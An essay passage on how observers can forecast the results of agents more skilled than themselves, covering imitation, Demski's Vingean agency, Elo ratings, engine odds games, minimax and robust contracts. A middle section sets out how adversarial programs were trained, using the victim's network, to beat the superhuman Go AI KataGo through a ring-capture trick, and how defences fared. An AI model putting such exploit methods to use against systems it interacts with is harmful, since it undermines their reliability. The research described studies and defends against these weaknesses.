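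Copying an expert can also be worse than ignoring the expert. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with several doors. In the four-door version, the first door needs a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the door worth 2. A player who knows the code but not the expert's secret does best by always opening the first door, for a reward of 1. A learner who imitates the expert never opens the first door, because the expert never does. It picks among the other three at random and gets −2/3 on average. Weihs and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator without the expert's information, like this learner, plays the average of what the expert does across situations the imitator can't tell apart.

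Chess programmers have built machines similar to RandomBlue. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million games that people had played online. Allie gives a probability to every possible next move, and the move it rates most likely is the one the person played 55.7 percent of the time. One version of Allie draws its moves from these probabilities. Another also looks ahead, and does so for longer in positions where it predicts that a person would stop to think. In games against people with a wide range of skill, that version's strength was within 49 rating points of its opponents' on average, much closer than the versions that didn't look ahead.

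*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had already reported that imitation alone is of limited use for modelling strong human players. Adding a suitable amount of search made its programs both stronger and better at predicting human moves. The two-move example would lead us to expect this, because looking ahead gives the imitator some of the information the strong player acted on.

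These programs are an imperfect test, however, because the observer in the thought experiment forecasts the champion's move in every position, while a real program learns only from positions reached by the players it imitates. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that a program trained to imitate a player who searches will drift into different positions from those in its training games when it plays without searching. That drift may explain some of its weakness.

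### Why the sum fails

In the example with X and Y, the observer's beliefs are consistent because the result depends on a hidden case as well as on the move. The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue is more puzzling because a real game of chess has no hidden case. Both players see the whole board, and the complete list of moves determines who wins.

Suppose the observer could write down their forecast for every position that might arise. They could then multiply the probabilities along each possible game, and add up the totals for all the games that Deep Blue wins:

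P(win) = sum over all winning games of P(move 1) × P(move 2 | move 1) × …

The observer's forecasts for Deep Blue and RandomBlue are the same in every position, so if the observer plays the same way against both, the forecasts must add up to the same chance of winning for each machine. That chance is exactly right for RandomBlue, which draws its moves from those probabilities, but far too low for Deep Blue. An observer who expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue therefore holds contradictory beliefs.

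Nobody notices the contradiction in practice because the sum is too long to compute. With 35 legal moves at each turn and 40 moves by each player, there are more than 10^120 possible games. According to Yudkowsky and Arbital, the difference depends on a lack of logical omniscience, the idealized ability to see every consequence of what one already knows. The observer knows the rules and can see the position, which together determine whether the queen sacrifice works, but can't work out the answer.

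A logically omniscient observer would see which moves win. If they also knew that Deep Blue always finds such a move, they would give the sacrifice a high probability where it works and almost none where it fails, instead of 2 percent in every position that looks promising. A copy that drew its moves from this better forecast would win as often as Deep Blue. In the example with X and Y, an observer who could tell the cases apart would predict the champion's move with certainty, and a copy made from that prediction would win 63 percent of the time. The old copy would still win only 55.8 percent of the time, but the observer would no longer expect it to choose the same moves as the champion.

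One of Yudkowsky's readers asked what would happen if Kasparov supplied the forecasts himself. The machine would easily beat most people, but it might still lose to Kasparov, because he cannot be sure what he will decide after thinking about a position. If he had solved chess, he could assign the right move a probability of 100 percent each time, and the machine would be as strong as he was.

An ordinary observer should keep the forecast that Deep Blue will win and distrust the forecast they get by adding up their beliefs about the moves. The first forecast rests on what they know about Deep Blue's competence, which they cannot turn into better guesses about each move. Anyone who designs a program smarter than themselves faces a similar problem when they must approve it without knowing what it will do.

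### An agent who knows more than the observer

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, took up this kind of uncertainty in 2022. He imagines that Bob believes Alice knows everything Bob knows, and possibly more. Bob doesn't need to share her goals, but he expects her actions to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of. Since he can't predict what she will do, he can narrow down his expectations only by working out what would be good or bad for her goals. Demski uses the term "Vingean agency" for what Bob sees in Alice.

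At the other extreme, Alice's behaviour is so simple that Bob can predict all of it. In the many cases between these extremes, each of them knows something the other doesn't. Demski suggests that Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits belongs roughly at the first extreme. He places Flint's account, in which a system returns to its target after a disturbance, at the other, because it assumes an observer who can follow the whole system through time.

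At the first end of Demski's spectrum, Bob can take Dennett's intentional stance with little need to attribute beliefs to Alice. He doesn't think she is mistaken about anything, so his best estimate of what she believes is whatever he believes himself. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese to the left without separately recording that Alice thinks so.

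The observer's estimate can equal the average estimate the observer expects from the champion, even though the two disagree in each case. The champion gives Y either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of winning, depending on the case. The observer can't tell which case it is, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the champion's estimate is 90 percent. The observer therefore expects the champion's estimate to be 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 percent on average, which is also the observer's own estimate.

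A reader raised a harder case, in which Bob is a mediocre physicist and Alice has just invented general relativity. Bob knows she believes that space and time are relative, but he doesn't understand what this means and will keep using Newton's physics for his own predictions. Demski replied that Bob can accept Alice's statement as true without understanding it, so he still doesn't need a separate model of her beliefs. Demski was less sure what Bob should do if Alice started writing unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard. Bob might then have to keep track of what she tends to write without being able to connect it to anything he believes about the world.

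The simplification also depends on Alice knowing everything that Bob knows. Another reader pointed out that a very intelligent agent may not have seen some evidence. If the traveller on the way to the airport has just heard on the radio that a bridge is closed, and the driver hasn't, the traveller should expect the driver to head for the bridge. To predict that, the traveller has to think about what the driver believes, however well the driver knows the city.

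Vingean agency disappears once Bob can calculate everything Alice will do, because he no longer has to rely on her goals to predict the result. Demski thinks this matters because several well-known theorems in decision theory assume an observer who can predict all of an agent's choices, including choices it will never face. They then show that the agent behaves as if it had certain beliefs and preferences. An observer who knows that much can't be in Bob's position, so the theorems leave out the situation where thinking about Alice's goals is most useful.

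The reader emrik didn't see why it was a problem that someone who can calculate the details doesn't need the abstraction, since this is true of every abstraction. Anyone can predict that a helium balloon will rise by comparing the densities of helium and air. With enough computing power, they could make the same prediction by following every molecule, but that isn't an objection to the concept of density.

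Demski's reply did not dispute the general point. He was troubled that expected utility theory, the best-developed account of agency, makes no empirical predictions and has little connection with other accounts of optimization. He compared this to trying to understand entropy without any notion of uncertainty. A theory might describe every atom of a balloon and still fail to explain why warm air keeps it inflated.

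Emrik is right that a concept can be good even if a better-informed observer could do without it. But Vingean agency differs somewhat from density. The gas in the balloon has the same density whether or not anyone has calculated the path of each molecule. Vingean agency is a relation between what Alice knows and what Bob knows, so it disappears when Bob catches up. Alice's competence remains, just as the champion in the example wins 63 percent of the time regardless of who is watching.

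Demski suggests that agency in general might be Vingean agency from some perspective. He understands how ants find the food in his house, so they have little Vingean agency for him, but most of the time he still finds it easier to think that they simply find it.

### Whether the observer would copy the choice

Demski's 2023 essay *Meaning and Agency* turns the idea into a test. Alice, now the observer, asks what she would choose if she were pursuing a certain goal and had just learned Bob's choice. If she would copy his choice, whatever it was, she endorses him as an optimizer for that goal.

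In the example with X and Y, suppose the observer wants the player to win and can pick the move after learning what the player would choose. If the champion chooses Y, the observer should pick Y too, because it has a 90 percent chance of winning and X has only 60. If the random copy chooses Y, the observer should still pick X, since Y has only an 18 percent chance. The observer therefore endorses the champion but not the copy, despite having given both the same probability of choosing Y. A fallible expert passes the test if Y wins at least 60 percent of the time when the expert chooses it, which requires q to be at least 0.625.

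The endorsement test uses only what the observer actually believes, so it also avoids a difficulty with measuring optimization in bits. Yudkowsky scores the friend's drive to the airport by comparing the result with what would happen if the car turned at random. But the traveller knows the friend is driving, so they don't believe the car will turn at random. To make the comparison, they have to imagine the drive without the friend's skill while keeping everything else the same, and Demski doubts that there is a general way to do this.

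It gives only a yes or no answer, while bits measure degree. Demski proposed comparing two advisers by asking whose choice Alice would still follow after learning the other's. A reader showed that this does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three advisers each say 0 or 1, and Alice is trying to guess which way a coin fell. Yves is wrong a quarter of the time, and Zoe only once in a hundred. Xavier knows nothing about the coin, but says 1 when Zoe is wrong and 0 when she is right. Alice should follow Yves over Xavier, and Zoe over Yves. But if she hears from both Zoe and Xavier, and Xavier says 1, she should guess the opposite of what Zoe says. Demski accepted the example and wondered whether another measure would avoid the problem.

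Another reader noticed that Alice can endorse only agents whose decisions she couldn't improve on. If she plays chess better than Bob, she won't endorse his moves, even though he is trying to win. Someone else made a similar point about children, who are obviously agents although adults do most things better. Demski answered that children often surprise him in pursuit of their own goals, and that an observer can also judge an agent from a deliberately limited point of view, with less information or less time to think. A grandmaster could recognize a beginner as an agent by considering how the moves would look to another beginner.

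## Forecasts from a track record

An observer who can't judge a champion's moves can still look up the champion's results. Chess federations and websites turn results into ratings, using the system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed or something close to it. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or 0.99.

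An expected score counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A score of 0.76 per game over a hundred games could come from 76 wins and 24 losses, or from 52 wins and 48 draws. To forecast "White wins" from the ratings, an observer therefore also needs an estimate of how often such players draw. The forecast that gave Kasparov a 60 percent chance of beating Mr. G and a 30 percent chance of drawing implies an expected score of 0.75, which corresponds to a rating lead of 191 points.

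After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant, often 20. A player with an expected score of 0.76 gains 4.8 points by winning and loses 15.2 by losing the game. Players who keep doing better than the forecasts gain points until the forecasts match their results.

Optimization in bits compares one result with all possible results, whereas a rating compares an agent with other agents. Ratings can therefore be used to forecast games between players who have never met. Suppose Ann outscores Ben by 3 to 1, and Ben outscores Carol by 3 to 1. Each lead corresponds to 191 points, so Ann leads Carol by 382, and the formula predicts that she will outscore Carol by 9 to 1. This assumes that skill is transitive, meaning that someone who usually beats Ben will also usually beat the people Ben beats. Transitivity is an empirical fact about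 players, and the rules of chess don't guarantee it.

The formula is least reliable when the rating gap is very large. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and used the formula to calculate a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2853, and a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating the chess program Stockfish 14. titotal did not take these figures literally, because a win against Carlsen would depend mostly on whether he was drunk, and a win against Stockfish on stumbling upon a bug in its code.

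Players with smaller but still very large rating leads sometimes lose. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes a win by Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, over Andrey Esipenko, one of the world's leading grandmasters. By the formula, a player rated 1858 should score about 0.8 points per hundred games against an opponent rated 2700. People play so many games that a few such upsets should happen, and this one made the news because such upsets are rare.

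### How well programs predict single moves

Maia is a series of programs that predict a person's next chess move from the position and the players' ratings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third version and compared it with earlier programs, including Allie. The test used 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out the first ten moves and everything after a player's clock fell below 30 seconds.

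| Program | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

Six years of work added 5.5 percentage points. Nobody expects the figure to approach 100%, because even the same amateur does not always choose the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out.

Some of the recent gains come from giving the program more information about the player's circumstances. *Otter* (2026) reports an accuracy of 47.6 percent for a version that uses only the current position and 55.2 percent for the full version, which also uses time and the game's history. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) gave their program both players' clocks. On the kind of positions Maia-3's developers had used, it predicted 57.9 percent of moves,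 compared with 57.5 percent for Maia-3. With very fast games and time trouble included, the figures were 56.8 and 55.5 percent. When players had less than 5 percent of their time left, the program led by almost five percentage points.

If an observer has a 57 percent chance of predicting each move, and the moves are treated as independent, the chance of predicting all forty of one player's moves in a game is about 1 in 6 billion. But the observer can calculate before the game starts that a player with an 800-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.99.

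But the result is not always easier to predict than the moves. If two players have the same rating, the formula gives each an expected score of 0.5, which doesn't help predict the winner. Looking at the board helps somewhat. Dziwniel and Lu also had their program predict wins, draws and losses from positions in the middle of games, and it was right 64.9 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. With 35 legal moves to choose from, a random guess at the next move would be right about 3 percent of the time, so the 57 percent accuracy for moves is more impressive. Predicting the result without knowing the moves requires a gap in skill. Online chess sites mostly pair people of similar strength, so the results of those games are hard to predict even though the moves are quite predictable.

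Forecasts from a track record can also be wrong when the record averages over different conditions, such as how much time chess players have left. Chess programmers measure how bad a mistake is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In Dziwniel and Lu's sample, people with plenty of time lost about 60 centipawns per move, and people about to run out of time lost 136. A version of the program that wasn't given the clock times learned one average style of play, so it played slightly worse than people who had time to think and much better than people who didn't.

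### Starting without a queen

Ratings come from games in which both sides start with the same pieces. In an odds game, the stronger player starts with some pieces missing. titotal played Stockfish without its queen and lost only one game in ten, although the chance of winning even one was less than one in a million according to the formula. When Stockfish was missing two bishops instead, the games split about evenly. When it was missing a rook, titotal lost about twenty games before getting a draw and played another thirty before winning. When it was missing only a knight, Stockfish won every game.

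The method was to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 pawns, a rook 5, and a bishop or knight 3, titotal started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30 percent. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, the count was 27 to 18, an advantage of 50 percent. The exchanges also left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

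The experiment shows that a skill gap can't overcome every disadvantage, but it is a poor guide to how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, because nobody had designed Stockfish to play without a queen. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, explained that such engines choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly, so they pass up attacks that would work only if the opponent made a mistake. Those attacks are the best hope in a position that is lost against perfect play. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has since produced engines for odds games, and the one that plays without a queen was trained against a model of strong human players.

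Leela had much better results than the engine Komodo when each started without a knight. titotal had found a report of a grandmaster winning 80 percent of his games against Komodo with that handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that a Leela engine without a knight beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these engines on his home computers, describes Hikaru Nakamura's matches in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost by 14 to 2 when Leela was missing a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it was missing a rook. He drew a match of very fast games against Leela without a queen. Kaufman wrote in December 2025 that a person needed to be close to International Master strength, or about 2400, to break even in fast games against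 Leela without its queen, so titotal, rated 1100, would presumably have lost badly.

In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could outscore an engine that gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 games at the slowest speed allowed, three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose fast-chess rating is above 2700, outscored the engine, by 20 to 14.

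These engines also show how much a rating depends on conditions. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of games in which Leela played without a rook:

| | Human players' average rating | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast games | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Slow games | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

A performance rating is the rating at which the formula would have predicted the actual score. In the slow games, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 0.71, which corresponds to a lead of 155 points over the average opponent. Its performance ratings in the slow and faster games differ by almost 600 points, even though the engine and the handicap were the same. Leela moved quickly in both sets, so most of the difference probably comes from the extra time the humans had. Some also comes from the choice of opponents.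 Leela's settings assume an opponent strong enough to break even, so it often lets a player who opens well repeat moves and take a draw. Weaker players accept the draw instead of playing on as stronger players do, which lowers Leela's rating against weak fields.

The value of a handicap also varies with skill. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an International Master, about 600 to an 1800-rated student playing Kaufman, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The value falls because a beginner will soon blunder the knight back. When titotal was a child, titotal's father could win their games without a queen, but Stockfish cannot beat titotal with that handicap now.

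### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

Even without a handicap, a track record can fail to predict the result if the opponent is unlike any in the record. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat it. Their best adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the adversary still won 72 percent. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

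Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

While choosing its moves, the adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's likely replies. It used these predictions to learn where KataGo goes wrong, not to copy KataGo's play, and it learned nothing useful about playing Go against anyone else.

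KataGo's developer began adding examples of the trick to its training in December 2022, and the improved program beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested whether such defences would hold against new adversaries. They also tried nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns improving.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
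|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

A program with a different kind of neural network also lost to ring attacks. The defences helped, since more search now made the adversaries lose many more games. But each defended program had mostly learned to stop the attacks it had seen, and small variations that a human could handle just as easily still worked. One adversary against the December 2023 version used a new trick that didn't involve a ring.

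*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (December 2025) still used the original 97 percent result to illustrate how a leading program can lose to opponents that amateurs defeat. The published tests of KataGo's defences end with the May 2024 version, so it is unclear whether a new adversary could beat the 2026 versions.

### Skill that runs in circles

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No set of ratings can describe this cycle. The adversary's 97 percent score against KataGo puts it 604 points above KataGo. If KataGo is 1,500 points above an amateur who beats the adversary, the adversary should be 2,104 points above that amateur, who should then score only about one point in 180,000 games against it.

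The simplest case is a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If three chess players in a circle each score 75 percent against the next, all three have the same total score and get the same rating. The formula then predicts 50 percent for every game, which matches each player's average score but is wrong for every pairing.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind studied how common such circles are. They picture a game's strategies as an upright spinning top. Height represents skill, and higher strategies generally beat lower ones. Width represents the variety of strategies at the same level that beat one another in circles. The top is wide in the middle, where equally strong players can have very different styles, and narrows toward its upper end, because nearly perfect play leaves little to exploit.

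Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to this picture, which implies that matches involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. The result is a problem for anyone who equates "superhuman" with "near the tip". However, a perfect player would have no such weakness, so the result may only show that KataGo is further from perfect play than its record against humans suggested. An observer who has only seen KataGo beat everyone can't tell how far from perfect it still is.

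### How much a large gap settles

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky (November 2025), argues for trusting forecasts based on a gap in chess ratings. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, is about to face a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi, and puts his own chances at 40 percent. Another character, Tessa, tells him that this would require a rating of 2330, only 70 points below the minimum for Assi's title. Humman answers that no single number can describe a chess player, because players are good at different tactics and everyone has bad days. He then loses to Assi without noticing how badly. The dialogue goes on to apply the argument to people who doubt that a machine could be much smarter than humans.

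Tessa grants nearly all of Humman's facts. She says ratings require only that comparisons between clearly unequal players be "mostly transitive most of the time", not that anyone have a single quantity of skill in their head. To explain, she imagines every position that might arise between Humman and Mr. Neumann, the town's best player, and draws an arrow in each one toward whoever would probably choose the better move. The arrows don't all point the same way, but if ninety percent point to Neumann, he will win most games. The forecast already includes sleep and other accidents, which is one reason it is 75 percent instead of 100. Tessa adds that Assi surely has weaknesses too, but that doesn't mean Humman could find them.

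One commenter called the arrows a bogus explanation, while agreeing that ratings work. Whether a move is good can depend on the opponent. The same knight move might be strong against a cautious player and weak against an aggressive one, so player A could usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The commenter's own explanation relied on the spinning top and on a theorem that guarantees that chess has a strategy no opponent can exploit. In this view, Humman is right that players have different strengths, but wrong that this matters most among the best players.

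Another reader replied that Humman is far from the top, so his mistake comes much earlier. Between two players picked at random, the difference in skill nearly always matters more than style. Style matters among players who have been selected for similar skill, as the world's best players have. So the best player at slow chess may not be the best at fast chess, but a visiting master beats everyone at the local club at any speed.

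A calculation supports this reply. Suppose a good or bad match of styles adds or subtracts 191 rating points, enough to turn an even contest into one with 75–25 odds.

| Lead in general skill | Expected score, bad match of styles | Expected score, good match |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 800 points | 0.97 | 0.997 |

Yudkowsky's argument holds as long as the effect of style is modest compared with the rating gap. Style decides who the favourite is when the lead is 50 points, but it hardly matters when the lead is 800.

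The Go adversary is a case where it isn't modest. Tessa weighs her arrows by how often each position comes up when the two players meet in practice. KataGo would choose the better move in nearly every position from ordinary games, but the adversary steers toward the few where it wouldn't. Tessa's remark about finding weaknesses still has some force, because no human discovered this one through ordinary play against KataGo. Discovering it took a great deal of computation and access to KataGo's network. Once the trick was known, though, people far weaker than KataGo could use it. A large gap in strength therefore protects the stronger side well against opponents who play normally, but much less against one who has studied it.

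Even a player that nobody can exploit may have a strange record. A third reader imagined two programs that never spoil a won or drawn position. One sets problems for its opponent in every position, so it beats humans every time. The other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, the second program would draw with the world champion and with any beginner who accepted its offer. Its rating would settle near the average rating of its opponents.

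### When a record transfers

A forecast based on a track record is reliable only to the extent that the new situation resembles those in the record. In chess, removing the stronger player's queen can cancel a rating lead of more than 2,000 points, and giving the weaker player an hour to think instead of three minutes may cancel several hundred. If the conditions change, the observer needs results from the new conditions, such as those Kaufman collected for his engines, because the old rating doesn't measure how well a player copes with a handicap.

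The opponents also have to be similar. KataGo's victories over professionals were good evidence about its next game against a professional, but not about a game against a program built to beat it, even though that program was much weaker than any professional.

Finally, the situation has to leave room for skill to matter. Suppose a coin toss decides half of all games and chess decides the rest. A player with an 800-point lead then scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.75, and looks only 186 points better than the opponent. More skill could not raise the score above 0.75. Too great a handicap also limits the score, since even a perfect player can't win with only a king.

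Civilization A is badly placed on all these counts when it tries to predict civilization B. It has never seen B deal with anyone, and the two share no opponents through whom A could compare them. If A can infer that B has survived and commands large resources, it has some evidence that B is competent at whatever that required. But B's success in its own surroundings doesn't show how it treats a partner it can never meet. If B reasons about A while deciding, A also has to consider that B may behave more like the opponent that had studied KataGo than like KataGo's ordinary opponents.

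## Forecasts from proof and from a known plan

Some outcome forecasts need no track record because they follow from the rules of the game. In the board game Hex, Red and Blue take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagons. Red wins by connecting the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and Blue wins by connecting the left and right edges. John Nash proved that whoever moves first can force a win, but his proof doesn't provide a strategy for doing so.

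### A win without a winning move

A full Hex board always contains exactly one winning chain, so the game can't end in a draw and one of the players can force a win. *Using Brouwer's fixed point theorem* (2014) explains why by working backward from a full board, where the winner is already settled. When one cell is empty, the last move settles the winner. When two cells are empty, the player to move can force a win if at least one move leads to a position that they win, and otherwise the opponent can. Repeating this step back to the empty board shows which player wins from each position if neither makes a mistake.

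Zermelo's theorem generalizes this to every finite game in which two players take turns, both see the full state of the game, and no move depends on chance. In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw.

Nash's argument, known as strategy stealing, shows which player it is in Hex:

1. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always wins.
2. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and act as though the opponent were now starting the game.
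3. The first player would then answer every move as the winning strategy prescribes, with the colours swapped and the board reflected to match.
4. If the strategy called for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player would place a stone on any empty cell and ignore that one instead.
5. An extra stone never hurts its owner, so the first player would win.
6. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. The first player must have one.

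The argument needs a symmetric board and a game in which an extra stone does no harm, as *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) points out. It doesn't work for chess, where a player sometimes loses only because they have to move. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) mentions that it also fails under the common swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's opening stone. After any opening, one side can force a win, so a perfect second player picks that side.

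A spectator can therefore be certain that a perfect player moving first will win on a board of any size, without knowing where that player will put the first stone. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether the proof could somehow be used to find the move. They considered a broad class of games like Hex, in which players claim items from a shared pool and each tries to complete a winning set. Finding a winning first move in these games is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.

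To prove this, they started from other researchers' proof that it is PSPACE-hard to work out who wins on a half-filled Hex board. They built a new game from two copies of such a board and two tokens. The player with the red token has to win as Red on at least one board, and the player with the blue token has to win as Blue on both. A player who gets both tokens wins at once, so when one player takes a token, the other must take the remaining one. Strategy stealing guarantees that the first player can win the new game. But taking the blue token is a winning first move only if Blue can force a win on the original board. Anyone who could find the winning first move would therefore know who wins on the half-filled board.

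This result is about the class as a whole, and in some of its games a winning first move is easy to find. In one, players take turns claiming lines between dots, and the first to own every line within some group of, say, five dots wins. With enough dots a draw is impossible, so the first player can force a win. All opening moves are equivalent, so the first player can start with any of them, and choosing a move becomes difficult only after that.

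### The value of a game

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers finite zero-sum games in which the players choose at the same time, such as rock-paper-scissors. Zermelo's theorem doesn't cover simultaneous choices. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Every game the minimax theorem covers has a value, v. One player can secure an average of at least v, whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can hold that player to an average of at most v. Either player may have to choose at random to do this.

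Suppose A and B each show between one and four fingers. If the total is even, B pays A $1, and if it is odd, A pays B $1. If A shows an odd number half the time, at random, A breaks even on average against anything B does. B can do the same, so the value of the game is 0. But A could show an odd number half the time by choosing with equal chances between one and two fingers, between three and four, or among all four numbers. An observer who knows that both players are perfect can forecast an average of 0, but the probability that A will show three fingers could be anything from 0 to 50 percent.

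The value v is unique even when a player has several optimal strategies. Whichever optimal strategies the two players use, A gets at least v and at most v, so A gets exactly v.

All these results concern perfect play. Nash's proof does not imply that the first player will win a game of Hex between two beginners, and a strong player moving second will usually beat a weak one. An observer still needs something like Elo ratings to forecast a game between real players. If only one player is perfect, the game's value sets a minimum for that player's average result but no maximum. Suppose B always shows one finger in the finger game. A perfect A who keeps choosing at random still breaks even, but an ordinary player who noticed the habit could win every round.

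The minimax theorem also helps little with the prisoner's dilemma, which isn't zero-sum. The two payoffs add up to 6 if both players cooperate and to 2 if both defect. Without knowing anything about B, A can guarantee at most 1, by defecting.

### At least as good as a known plan

An observer can often predict what an imperfect agent will achieve by thinking of a plan the agent could carry out. A beginner who knows how to checkmate a lone king with a king and a rook can be sure that Kasparov would win from that position. Kasparov may use a quicker method that the beginner has never seen, but he wouldn't choose a worse one. Demski's Bob reasons the same way when he expects Alice to achieve her own goals at least as well as she would by following the best plan he can think of for her.

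The bound holds even for an imperfect agent, as long as the agent can carry out the plan and is competent enough not to choose a worse one. The observer doesn't have to know what else the agent could do, because more options can't make a competent agent worse off by its own standards.

An agent's competence can make other people worse off, however. If the beginner has the lone king, the forecast is that the beginner will lose. An observer benefits from an agent's competence only if the agent's success is somehow connected to their own.

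Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) studies a connection of this kind. An employer pays a worker a fixed share of the output. She knows one action the worker could take, but he may have others that she has never thought of and can't assign probabilities to. She can observe only his output, not his actions. She therefore judges each contract by the least it could earn her on average.

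Let a be the worker's share. The option she knows about produces y on average and costs the worker c in effort or money. Whatever he actually does produces Y on average and costs him C. He picks what is best for himself, so

aY − C ≥ ay − c

His cost C can't be negative, so aY is at least as large as aY − C, which gives

aY ≥ ay − c, and therefore Y ≥ y − c/a

Suppose the known option produces 100 and costs the worker 16, and his share of the output is 0.4. That option would earn him 40 − 16 = 24. Anything he prefers must earn him at least 24 after costs, so his share must come to at least 24 and the output to at least 24/0.4 = 60. The employer keeps the other 60 percent of the output, which is at least 36.

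If the known option were his only one, she would keep 60. If he discovers an effortless way to produce 61, he will switch to it, because 40 percent of 61 is 24.4, and she will keep only 36.6. That is 23.4 less than she would have kept under the known option, but no discovery can leave her with less than 36.

A larger share for the worker raises the output she can count on, but leaves her with less of it:

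| Worker's share | Output is at least | Employer keeps at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 16 |
| 30% | 46.7 | 32.7 |
| 40% | 60 | 36 |
| 50% | 68 | 34 |
| 80% | 80 | 16 |

The best share is √(c/y), which here is √0.16, or 0.4. Her guarantee is then (√y − √c)², or (10 − 4)² = 36.

Carroll's main result is that no other way of tying pay to output gives the employer a higher guarantee than a fixed share. Suppose she instead pays a bonus of 40 for any output of 50 or more. The known option still earns the worker 24. But if he can also produce exactly 50 without effort, he will do that instead, earning 40 and leaving her with 10. She knows only that the worker will earn at least a certain amount, so to guarantee her own income, she needs a rule that it rises by at least a set amount for each unit of his. Carroll shows that any contract with a guarantee contains such a rule, and that a fixed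 share applies it exactly.

In *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, Kambhampati (2022) found that the employer can do better by choosing at random between several fixed shares, because a hidden option that is bad for her under one share may be less bad under another. This helps only if she evaluates the lottery as a whole. Carroll proved, however, that letting the worker choose from a menu of contracts doesn't improve the employer's guarantee.

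### When the payoffs come apart

The worker's competence ensures only that he gets at least 24. The contract protects the employer because it lets him earn money only by producing output that she shares in.

The guarantee shrinks if he can gain in other ways. Suppose some of his hidden options give him a private benefit of up to 10, perhaps because he enjoys them or can use the employer's tools for a second job. He then needs only 14 from his share to match the known option, so output could fall to 14/0.4 = 35 and her part to 21. With a private benefit of 24, the 40 percent contract guarantees her nothing. She could raise his share, but no contract guarantees her anything once the benefit reaches 84, the whole surplus from the known option. Carroll gives the example of an agent who might be able to steal all the output.

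The result also assumes that the worker can never be paid less than zero. Without this limit, the employer could sell him the business for 84. He would be willing to pay, since he could produce 100 at a cost of 16 and break even. She would have her 84 whatever he did next.

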